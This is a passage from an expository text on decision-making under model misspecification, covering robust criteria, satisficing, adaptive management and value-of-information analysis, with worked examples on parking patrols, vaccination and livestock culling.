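The worst-case rule selects C, which scores 5 in every simulator but has a real score of only 2, the lowest of the three. Minimax regret and CVaR for the worst half select B, whose real score is also below its simulated minimum. More caution would not have helped, because C scores 5 under every possible weighting of the simulators.

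The equally weighted average selects A, which succeeds here by luck. If the omitted mechanism had been a habit of leaving town whenever a burst begins, A might have yielded nothing while C still yielded 5. When the real city differs greatly from every simulator, the simulated scores are weak evidence for any of these rules.

### A price on distance from the models

One remedy is to let the adversary choose models outside the uncertainty set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for decision makers who suspect that all their models are wrong. Its criterion uses both structured and unstructured models. Structured models are those that the decision maker can defend on scientific or practical grounds, such as the competing climate models behind a climate policy.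 Unstructured models are all other probability distributions, which have no theory behind them and serve as a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

The most convenient version gives a policy the score

min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × min over q in Q of D(p‖q) }.

Here u is the utility of the result, Q is the set of structured models, and D(p‖q) is the relative entropy between a distribution p and a structured model q. The adversary may pick any p, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of relative entropy between p and the nearest structured model. A low λ represents a strong fear that the models are wrong.

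The office doesn't have to search through all the unstructured models. An earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), shows that the score equals

min over q in Q of { −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)] }.

This is the entropic formula from the section on worst-case planning, but here it changes the probabilities of outcomes within each simulator rather than the weights of the simulators. The office computes one cautious score per simulator and takes the lowest.

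As λ grows without limit, the criterion becomes ordinary worst-case planning over the structured models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore call a worst-case planner "misspecification neutral". Such a planner is cautious about which model in the set is right but does not allow for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

In the parking example, suppose C's yearly result is 0 or 10 with equal probability in every simulator, while B's is always one point above or below its average. With utility equal to the score and λ = 5, C's lowest score falls from 5 to 2.8, but B's falls only from 4 to 3.9. A's lowest score is at most 1, because its average in simulator 4 is 1, so the office now chooses B. With λ above about 12, the office would choose C again.

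The score also guarantees a minimum real average, which falls gradually as reality moves away from the structured models. Rearranging the first formula shows that this minimum is the score minus λ times the relative entropy between reality and the nearest structured model. If C yields 10 in only one real year out of five, its real average is 2, the relative entropy is 0.19, and the guaranteed minimum is 2.8 − 5 × 0.19, or about 1.9.

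In the real city with the warning app, this choice would earn 3 instead of 2, though A would have earned 6. The improvement depends on how variable C's simulated results are. If every simulator predicted exactly 5 each year, C would keep its score of 5 at any λ, because relative entropy is infinite for an outcome that has zero probability in every model. The general criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allows distances without this infinite penalty, but the convenient formula above requires it. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* found a practical drawback of the same restriction. Relative-entropy sets built around past observations exclude any outcome not yet observed, and in almost all the experiments they did worse than sets built around a statistical model that covered the whole range.

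The criterion can also reject a policy that has the higher average result in every simulator. At λ = 5, it would rank C below a policy that always yields 4.5, even though C's average is above 4.5 in every simulator. This ranking makes sense if the simulators are wrong about how often good and bad years occur, but less so if C's results vary with the weather, because the simulators may model that variation well.

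Adding structured models lowers the best attainable score if λ stays the same, because the adversary has more starting points. But a richer set may also give the office less reason to fear that it has omitted a possibility. That would support a higher λ, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note could reverse the effect. An office that adds a simulator with a warning app should therefore reconsider λ at the same time.

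### Setting a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing starts from a result that the office would accept. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, let the decision maker set a target τ and then look for the policy with the smallest k such that

τ − E_P[score] ≤ k × distance(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

P̂ is the distribution of past observations, and the distance is usually the Wasserstein distance introduced earlier. Fragility, k, is the shortfall from the target per unit of distance from P̂. Because P̂ is at distance zero from itself, the policy must reach the target if future observations follow P̂.

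A worst-case score is guaranteed for all distributions within a chosen radius, but not beyond it. Robust satisficing allows some shortfall within that radius to limit the shortfall outside it. In the parking example, simulator 1 is the reference, and we assume that simulators 2, 3 and 4 are at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from it.

| Target | k for A | k for B | k for C | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
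| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | C |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.75 | misses target | B |
| 9 | 2 | misses target | misses target | A |

A target of 7 means giving up 30 per cent of the best score in the reference simulator, but it is not a measure of how far the real city is from that simulator. B scores 3 in the real city, 4 points below the target. A k of 0.75 allows a shortfall that large only at a distance of 5.3 or more, farther than any of the four simulators.

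In an example adapted from Long and colleagues, a worst-case plan fails when demand falls outside its uncertainty set. A health service stocks ten clinics, each of which may need up to 100 doses of a vaccine. A dose costs 1 unit if ordered in advance and 2 units in an emergency. The service expects total demand of at most 100 doses. In the worst case, all the demand arises at the clinic with the least stock, so advance orders for the other clinics are wasted. The worst-case plan is therefore to order nothing in advance, which costs at most 200 units if total demand stays within the expected limit. But if every clinic needs 100 doses, the emergency orders cost 2,000 units.

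With a target cost of 500 and no demand as the reference case, robust satisficing orders 50 doses for each clinic. This costs 600 if one clinic needs 100 doses and 1,500 if all ten do. Compared with the worst-case plan, the service pays three times as much in the first case and a quarter less in the second, where its limit on total demand was badly wrong. A larger uncertainty set would also have led the worst-case planner to order in advance, so the set is partly at fault, not only the worst-case rule.

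Long and colleagues tested the method on portfolios of ten simulated stocks and on a network of 20 shops. For the same average return, satisficing portfolios usually had a smaller average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases than portfolios built from a worst-case set. In the shop network, where the optimiser had only five past records of demand, satisficing lowered both the average cost and the cost in bad cases. The test data came from the same distributions as the records, so these experiments measure protection against having too little data and do not test protection against changes in society.

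The tests also suggest that a target is easier to set than a radius. The results changed smoothly with the target but sometimes jumped after small changes in the radius. When Long and colleagues enlarged the shops and the range of possible demand, the useful radii could change a great deal, but the useful targets stayed fairly stable as multiples of the lowest cost under the past records.

*From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies the same idea to a seller who designs offers without knowing how much buyers are willing to pay. The seller sets a revenue target no higher than the best expected revenue under the reference distribution. A policy office that sets its target at the equivalent maximum cannot trade any average performance for protection against errors in the reference distribution.

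### Performance under shifts outside the set

To test how well a method copes with a wrong uncertainty set, an experiment has to change the system by a different amount, or in a different way, than the method expects. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) tested a satisficing method this way on repeated decisions under changing conditions. One experiment simulated choosing insulin doses to keep blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of a desired level. The satisficing method did better than a distributionally robust one when the estimate of the shift was too small or too large. When the set was tight and correctly sized, the distributionally robust method could earn a higher total reward.

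The theory in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also suggests that the better method depends on what the office knows about the shift. Suppose a transport office knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because its compliance forecasts are typically wrong by 30 per cent either way. The paper's performance bound then favours a distributionally robust method, since the office can use that size as the radius. If the office knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size, the bound can favour satisficing. This could apply to an office that expects a warning app to lower compliance but has little idea by how much. In either case, the method with the better bound may still perform worse in a particular city.

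A policy's good performance inside the uncertainty set is a poor guide to its performance outside it. In Kim and Sreenath's drone experiment, tracking error rose by 143 per cent for PPO, 53 per cent for EPOpt and 24 per cent for RAPO when conditions changed from normal to harsh. PPO was more accurate than EPOpt under normal conditions, so an engineer who tested only within the training range would have had no reason to choose EPOpt.

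Some robust policies therefore keep part of their advantage outside the uncertainty set. Agrawal and colleagues also found this for unfamiliar shifts in their macroeconomic model. But the drone experiment is more relevant to a set that is too small than to one whose members all omit a mechanism.

### Policies that make their own set wrong

The Lucas critique implies that an uncertainty set may describe society accurately until the office acts on it. The real transition probabilities, P_π, depend on the whole policy π, not only on the present state and action. Records from the old policy π₀ provide information about P_π₀, but the score of a new policy π depends on P_π.

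An office can keep making this mistake. Suppose a hundred drivers park illegally in one of two streets, and the office has one patrol, which can cover one street a day. Last month the patrol stayed in North Street, so all the drivers parked in South Street. The office fits twenty simulators to last month's records, allows a 10 per cent margin, and computes that a patrol in South Street will catch at least 90 drivers a day. It announces the move, the drivers switch to North Street, and the patrol catches nobody. If the office refits its simulators to the new records, the best policy under them will be to move the patrol back.

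A patrol that picks a street at random each morning catches 50 drivers a day on average, wherever they park. An optimiser can find this policy only if the simulated drivers respond to the patrol rule, as the attackers did in the security games. The uncertainty set can then cover how quickly drivers notice a change and how they react to it. The uncertainty is now in the model of how drivers learn, which can also omit a mechanism.

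The remedies in this section do not solve the problem on their own, because a policy can itself move society further from the records. Under robust satisficing, a policy with k = 0.5 may change behaviour so much that society moves 6 units from the reference, so its shortfall can reach 3. Another policy with k = 1 that moves society by only 1 unit can fall short by at most 1. Robust satisficing ranks the first policy higher because it compares only k. The two-layer criterion has the same problem, since its coefficient λ does not depend on how strongly people react to each policy.

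The guarantee that remains also depends on the policy. If a familiar patrol schedule leaves d at 0.02 but an unfamiliar one raises it to 0.1, the possible loss in the earlier example grows from 3.8 to 19. The office could subtract more from the scores of policies that differ more from current practice. But it would need evidence about how d grows with that difference, which records from a single policy can't provide.

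Routine records can also miss changes that the policy did not cause. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study a simulator fitted to historical data from a system that later drifts. In their example, a shop sells out, and its records show that customers bought everything in stock but not whether they would have bought more. If a model estimates each action separately, refitting it to such data does not change its predictions for untried actions.

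Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss can grow with the square of the time horizon when only an untried action changes. For instance, if an untried patrol schedule's advantage over the present one grows by 100 euros each month, an office that keeps the present schedule loses 7,800 euros in the first year and 30,000 over two years. The office would not discover this loss by following the present schedule or by refitting the simulator to that schedule's results.

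Economists call it a self-confirming equilibrium when people act on beliefs that the results of their own actions never contradict. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) applies the two-layer criterion to such equilibria. Caution can prolong them, as with the obscure video that a cautious platform keeps passing over.

Trying other actions also means giving up some reward, with no benefit if nothing has changed. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, Parikh and colleagues found that when unsold stock cost little, no way of collecting new data improved on the original policy by more than a few per cent. When unsold stock was expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines, refitting the simulator to routine data earned the most in the cases where the shift had changed which order was best. When demand had shifted at many machines, deliberate experiments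 on a sample of them did best in most of the simulated cases.

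## Introducing the policy in stages and revising the set

An office can reduce its uncertainty by trying a new policy in a few places and using the results to revise its simulators. When the results rule out a simulator, the policy no longer needs protection against it, so the next version can be less cautious. The procedure is a loop:

1. Choose a few districts for the launch, and record what each simulator predicts for them.
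2. Launch the policy there and compare the results with the predictions.
3. Give more weight to the simulators that predicted well, and drop those that were clearly wrong.
4. Recompute the policy with the revised set.
5. Extend the policy to more districts if it still looks better than the present one, and repeat.

Ecologists call this adaptive management. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used it to set duck-hunting rules since 1995 (USFWS, 2006; *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season*). Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014) applied it to epidemics in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, adding a slower outer loop in which planners reconsider the objective, the available actions and the models.

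### Reweighting four simulators

Suppose the transport office stops its patrols in one district for a month, and compliance there falls only slightly. The probability of such a result was 0.4 under simulator 1, 0.3 under simulator 2, 0.2 under simulator 3 and 0.1 under simulator 4, and each simulator had a weight of 0.25. To update the weights by Bayes' rule, the office multiplies each simulator's weight by its probability, which gives 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025. It then divides these products by their sum, 0.25, to get new weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

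With the scores from the earlier table of four simulators, the average for policy A (occasional bursts) rises from 7 to 8.4, and the average for B (light patrols) rises from 6.5 to 7.1. CVaR for the worst half was higher for B but is now higher for A, by 7.0 to 6.4. The worst-case rule does not use the weights, so it still selects C (the present patrols). It will switch to A only when the office drops simulator 4, after which the lowest scores are 8 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C.

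Another such result would lower simulator 4's weight to 3.3 per cent. If the office drops simulators with weights below 5 per cent, two good months are enough to change the worst-case choice. If simulator 4 is right and the months are independent, two such results would occur only 1 per cent of the time. But the months may not be independent. If drivers take three months to notice that the patrols have gone, both results are misleading for the same reason.

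Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between the probabilities. If they had been 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, the new weights would have been the same, even if the result was far from every simulator's predictions. Any one precise figure is improbable when many are possible, so a low probability does not prove that a prediction was bad. The office should therefore check the trial as it checked its past records, by testing for each simulator whether the real result falls within the range that contains 99 per cent of its runs. If one of the four simulators is right, the result will fall outside all four ranges at most about 1 per cent of the time.

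When that happens, the office should stop expanding the policy, restore the old patrols in the trial district and find out from drivers and patrol crews what the simulators left out, rather than reweight the set. A new simulator built to explain the surprise has not yet predicted anything, so the office should test it in another small trial before relying on it.

### Methods that revise the set automatically

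EPOpt, the method that trains on the worst runs, also revises its set of simulators. After each run in the target system, it draws many combinations of parameters and calculates how probable the recorded movements would be under each. It uses these probabilities to reweight the combinations, fits a new distribution to them, and trains a new robust policy on that distribution.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopper whose true weight and ground friction were very unlikely under the starting distribution. After five runs in the target system, the method found a policy that kept the hopper moving forward without falling. After 11 runs it had a good policy, whereas learning without an ensemble would have taken more than 20,000. The target was another simulated hopper with the same equations, so the test did not include structural error. Each run also contained up to 1,000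 steps, far more data than a city gets from a month of patrols.

Drawing combinations from the starting distribution works badly if that distribution assigns the true combination almost no probability. In this test, Rajeswaran and colleagues instead drew them evenly from the whole range, but that takes much more computation when there are many parameters.

EPOpt has to retrain its policy after every revision. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving the policy the current uncertainty set as an input, along with the state. The set is a range for each parameter, described by its centre and width. The policy trains on many such sets, so it learns how cautious to be with each one. Training maximises CVaR over the parameter values in the set. While the policy runs, several neural networks estimate the parameters from recent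 events and the previous set. The mean of their estimates becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new width.

In one task, a robot arm has to put a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes, and the nearer box accepts only small pegs. The strength of the arm's movements is also unknown, but a few movements reveal it. The arm can't learn the peg's size without trying a box, so the policy needs to stay cautious only about size.

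Xie and colleagues tested each policy in 50 simulated versions of the task from each new uncertainty set and recorded its lowest score. Their method averaged 83.4. A version that updated the set but maximised the average result scored 73.7, and a policy that received the starting set but never updated it scored 70.6. EPOpt, trained for one large set, scored 43.2. On a four-legged robot, all the methods did about equally well.

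They also gave the policies starting sets that left out the true parameters. The methods that updated the set lost performance more slowly than those that didn't. However, the networks can only move the ranges of parameters already in the model, so the effects of an unmodelled warning app would appear in their estimates as something else, such as weaker deterrence.

### Finding the trial that could change the decision

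A trial is useful to the office only if its result could change the choice of policy. If the office knew which simulator was right, it would choose A for any of the first three and C for the fourth, for an average score of (10 + 9 + 8 + 5) / 4 = 8. Without that knowledge, its best choice is A, which averages 7. The difference, 100,000 euros a year, is the expected value of perfect information, the most that any trial could be worth to an office that maximises the average.

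All of this value comes from simulator 4, the only one in which A is not the best policy. A trial that distinguishes simulator 1 from simulator 2 is worth nothing, however precise it is. After the first result lowers simulator 4's weight to 10 per cent, perfect information is worth only 40,000 euros a year.

Shea and colleagues made this calculation for foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. The 2001 outbreak led to the slaughter of about 7 million animals, while scientists disagreed about how many farms to include in the cull. The study compares four culling policies under three models of how far the disease spreads between farms, and measures costs as the value of lost livestock in millions of pounds.

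| Animals to cull | Mostly short-range spread | Spread as in 2001 | Wide but thin spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On infected farms only | 85 | 5,129 | 284 | 1,833 |
| Also on farms exposed to infection | 55 | 1,901 | 221 | 726 |
| Also on neighbouring farms | 82 | 1,162 | 378 | 541 |
| On infected and exposed farms, and all within 3 km | 260 | 2,538 | 382 | 1,060 |

The original table lists 221 for neighbouring farms under wide but thin spread, but the study's averages imply about 378. If the models are weighted equally, the best fixed policy includes neighbouring farms and costs 541 million on average. Choosing the best policy for each model would reduce the average cost to 480 million, so knowing which model is correct is worth about 61 million.

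The authorities could obtain only part of the value of perfect information, because they would have to act before they knew which model was right. Shea and colleagues assumed that one month of monitoring would identify the right model and that changing the policy then would cost nothing. The best plan was to start with the smaller cull, on infected and exposed farms, and extend it after a month if necessary. This saved 20 million, about a third of the value of perfect information. If the planners gave the 2001 pattern half the weight, the best plan was to include neighbouring farms from the start, and the chance to revise the policy saved less than 1 million.

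Information is also worth little if nobody can act on it. In a simulated measles outbreak, Shea and colleagues found that knowing which ages were susceptible was most valuable when health workers could give about 35,000 doses a day. At lower rates, a campaign that included older children would take too long even if they needed the vaccine, while at higher rates workers could include them without first finding out whether they needed it. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response* identifies several scenarios in intensive-care planning during Covid-19 in which gathering more information before acting has no value.

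### Caution that prevents learning

The most useful action to try is often one that a cautious policy avoids. In *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions*, Atkins, Jewell and colleagues (2020) simulated an outbreak among about 5,000 people with a vaccine of unknown efficacy. Each infection cost 1 unit, each dose cost 0.6, and starting a campaign cost another 350. Given what the planner believed about the vaccine, a full campaign cost more on average than none.

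A planner who ignored learning therefore never vaccinated anyone and never found out whether the vaccine worked. A planner who took learning into account started the campaign, checked 35 vaccinated people and continued only if at least 14 were immune. This lowered the expected cost by about 3 per cent. In a second scenario, where the aim was to end the outbreak quickly, taking learning into account shortened the outbreak by almost 30 days, or 12 per cent.

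Both of these planners minimised the average cost. A worst-case planner is less likely to choose a trial. Suppose the transport office could try A in one of 20 equal districts for three months. If simulator 4 is right, A scores 4 points less than C across the whole city in a year, so the trial would lose about 5,000 euros. If the result let the office drop simulator 4, switching the city from C to A would gain at least 300,000 euros a year according to the remaining simulators. The strict worst-case rule still rejects the trial, because C guarantees a score of 5 and the trial can only lower that guarantee.

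Minimax regret would favour the trial if the trial could reliably show whether simulator 4 was right, because the office would then avoid C's large regret in the other three simulators. An office that uses the worst-case rule has to make an exception for learning, for example by setting aside a sum that it is prepared to lose.

Central banks face the same conflict. *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) isolates the part of a bank's policy that comes from deliberate experimentation when the bank is unsure whether higher inflation can lower unemployment. *Robustness and US Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008) adds the bank's fear that both its models and the weights it gives them are wrong. It finds that protecting against errors in the models affects the bank's decisions differently from protecting against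 errors in the weights.

### A budget for experiments

Parikh and colleagues formalise the sum set aside for learning as a budget. In their setting, one operator manages many similar units, such as vending machines, and a hidden variable, such as customer demand, may have changed since the operator fitted the simulator. At each review, the operator uses the simulator to estimate the cost of possible experiments and runs only those that fit the budget. Each experiment assigns actions at random to a sample of units for a fixed period, while the other units keep the current policy.

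They prove that no experiment can raise the expected total reward if the simulator is still correct. If the system has changed, an experiment can pay for itself in two situations:

- Routine data may fit several descriptions of the change that call for different actions. An experiment that identifies the right one brings a gain that grows with the number of units and the time remaining.
- The change may still be going on, with the refitted simulator lagging behind it. The experiment then helps if it leads the operator to switch policies sooner.

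If the same action is best under every description that fits the routine data, the experiment has drawbacks and no benefit. In the parking case, ordinary compliance figures might show how many drivers act from habit, and that might be enough to predict what drivers would do without patrols. But this works only if the simulator correctly links ordinary compliance to behaviour without patrols.

Routine records don't show changes in an untried action, so detecting one means paying to try the action. If nothing has changed and each try costs at least p euros, a detection method with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real change has an expected loss of at least 0.75p. A smaller budget therefore limits both the possible loss and the chance of detecting a change.

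Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock was expensive and a hidden rise in demand affected many machines, experiments raised profit by a median of 72 per cent over the original policy. Refitting to routine data raised it by 51 per cent. When nothing had changed, experiments reduced profit by about 2 per cent in most cases, close to the simulator's prediction. Two other methods explored on all machines without a budget; one lost 16 to 30 per cent and the other lost 87 to 96 per cent.

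Choosing experiments at random worked as well as ranking them by simulated gain when the shift was broad and mistakes were expensive. The simulator helped in deciding whether to experiment and in estimating the cost, but not in choosing which experiment to run.

The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The simulator must have been exactly right for the past, the same mechanism must govern all units, with only the hidden variable changing, and no unit's action may affect another unit. The result about when experiments are worthwhile also assumes that the hidden variable has a few possible values with known effects, and it ignores random variation in the data. All the evidence comes from simulation. Drivers who move between districts violate the assumption that units don't affect each other, so the transport office can use the idea of a budget but cannot rely on the guarantees.

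### Irreversible effects, spillovers and fairness

A small expected loss does not justify a trial that could do permanent harm. Parikh and colleagues also recorded how often each method ran out of money, and the unbudgeted methods did so most. Where possible, an office should start with the action it can extend or undo later, such as the smaller livestock cull. Waiting for more information can also be useful, and *Control fast or control smart* describes "real options" analysis, which estimates the value of waiting before starting disease control. But an epidemic keeps spreading in the meantime, so waiting can also cause irreversible harm.

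Spillovers can make a trial misleading. Suppose two districts each have 100 illegal parkers, and heavier patrols in the first cut the number there to 70. If 20 of the 30 who leave move to the second district, it now has 120, and the districts differ by 50 even though the total has fallen by only 10. The office can choose trial districts far from the comparison districts and count parkers in the areas between them. It should also have each simulator predict the results of the trial itself, with heavier patrols in one district but not in its neighbours, rather than the results of a citywide policy.

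Fairness also limits which trials are acceptable. In the vending-machine study, testing a sample of machines benefits those outside the sample. In a trial with people, participants bear the risk while most of the benefit may go to others, and selecting participants at random does not compensate those who are harmed.

The school district described earlier has few records of pupils who speak another language at home, so it would learn the most from a trial among them. But that trial would also place the risk on a group that the present lessons may already serve badly. The district could first try the new lessons with other pupils to check for serious problems, then run a short trial in this group and offer extra teaching to anyone who falls behind.

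### Rules for stopping and reverting

An office should write its stopping rule before launch, when nobody has a result to defend. The rule should name the measure, the threshold, the date of each check and the person who can restore the old policy. It should cover both harm to participants and results that fall outside every simulator's predicted range.

Atkins and colleagues' threshold of 14 immune people out of 35 is a complete rule of this kind. If the vaccine protects half the people who receive it, the rule will stop a worthwhile campaign about 9 per cent of the time. It will continue a wasteful campaign about 14 per cent of the time if the vaccine protects only 30 per cent. The right threshold also depends on the objective. It rose to 21 when the aim was to shorten the outbreak, because a weak campaign can make an outbreak last longer.

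Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the office tests each month's results separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the monthly chance to 0.4 per cent reduces the yearly chance to about 5 per cent, but makes real harm harder to detect. If restoring the patrols costs much less than a collapse in compliance, the office should accept more false alarms.

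The threshold must also allow for delay. Suppose compliance can fall by 10 percentage points a month, the figures arrive a month late and the patrol crews need another month to return. Compliance can then fall by 20 points between the month the figures describe and the patrols' return. An office that cannot accept compliance below 60 per cent has to order the patrols back when the reported figure falls to 80.
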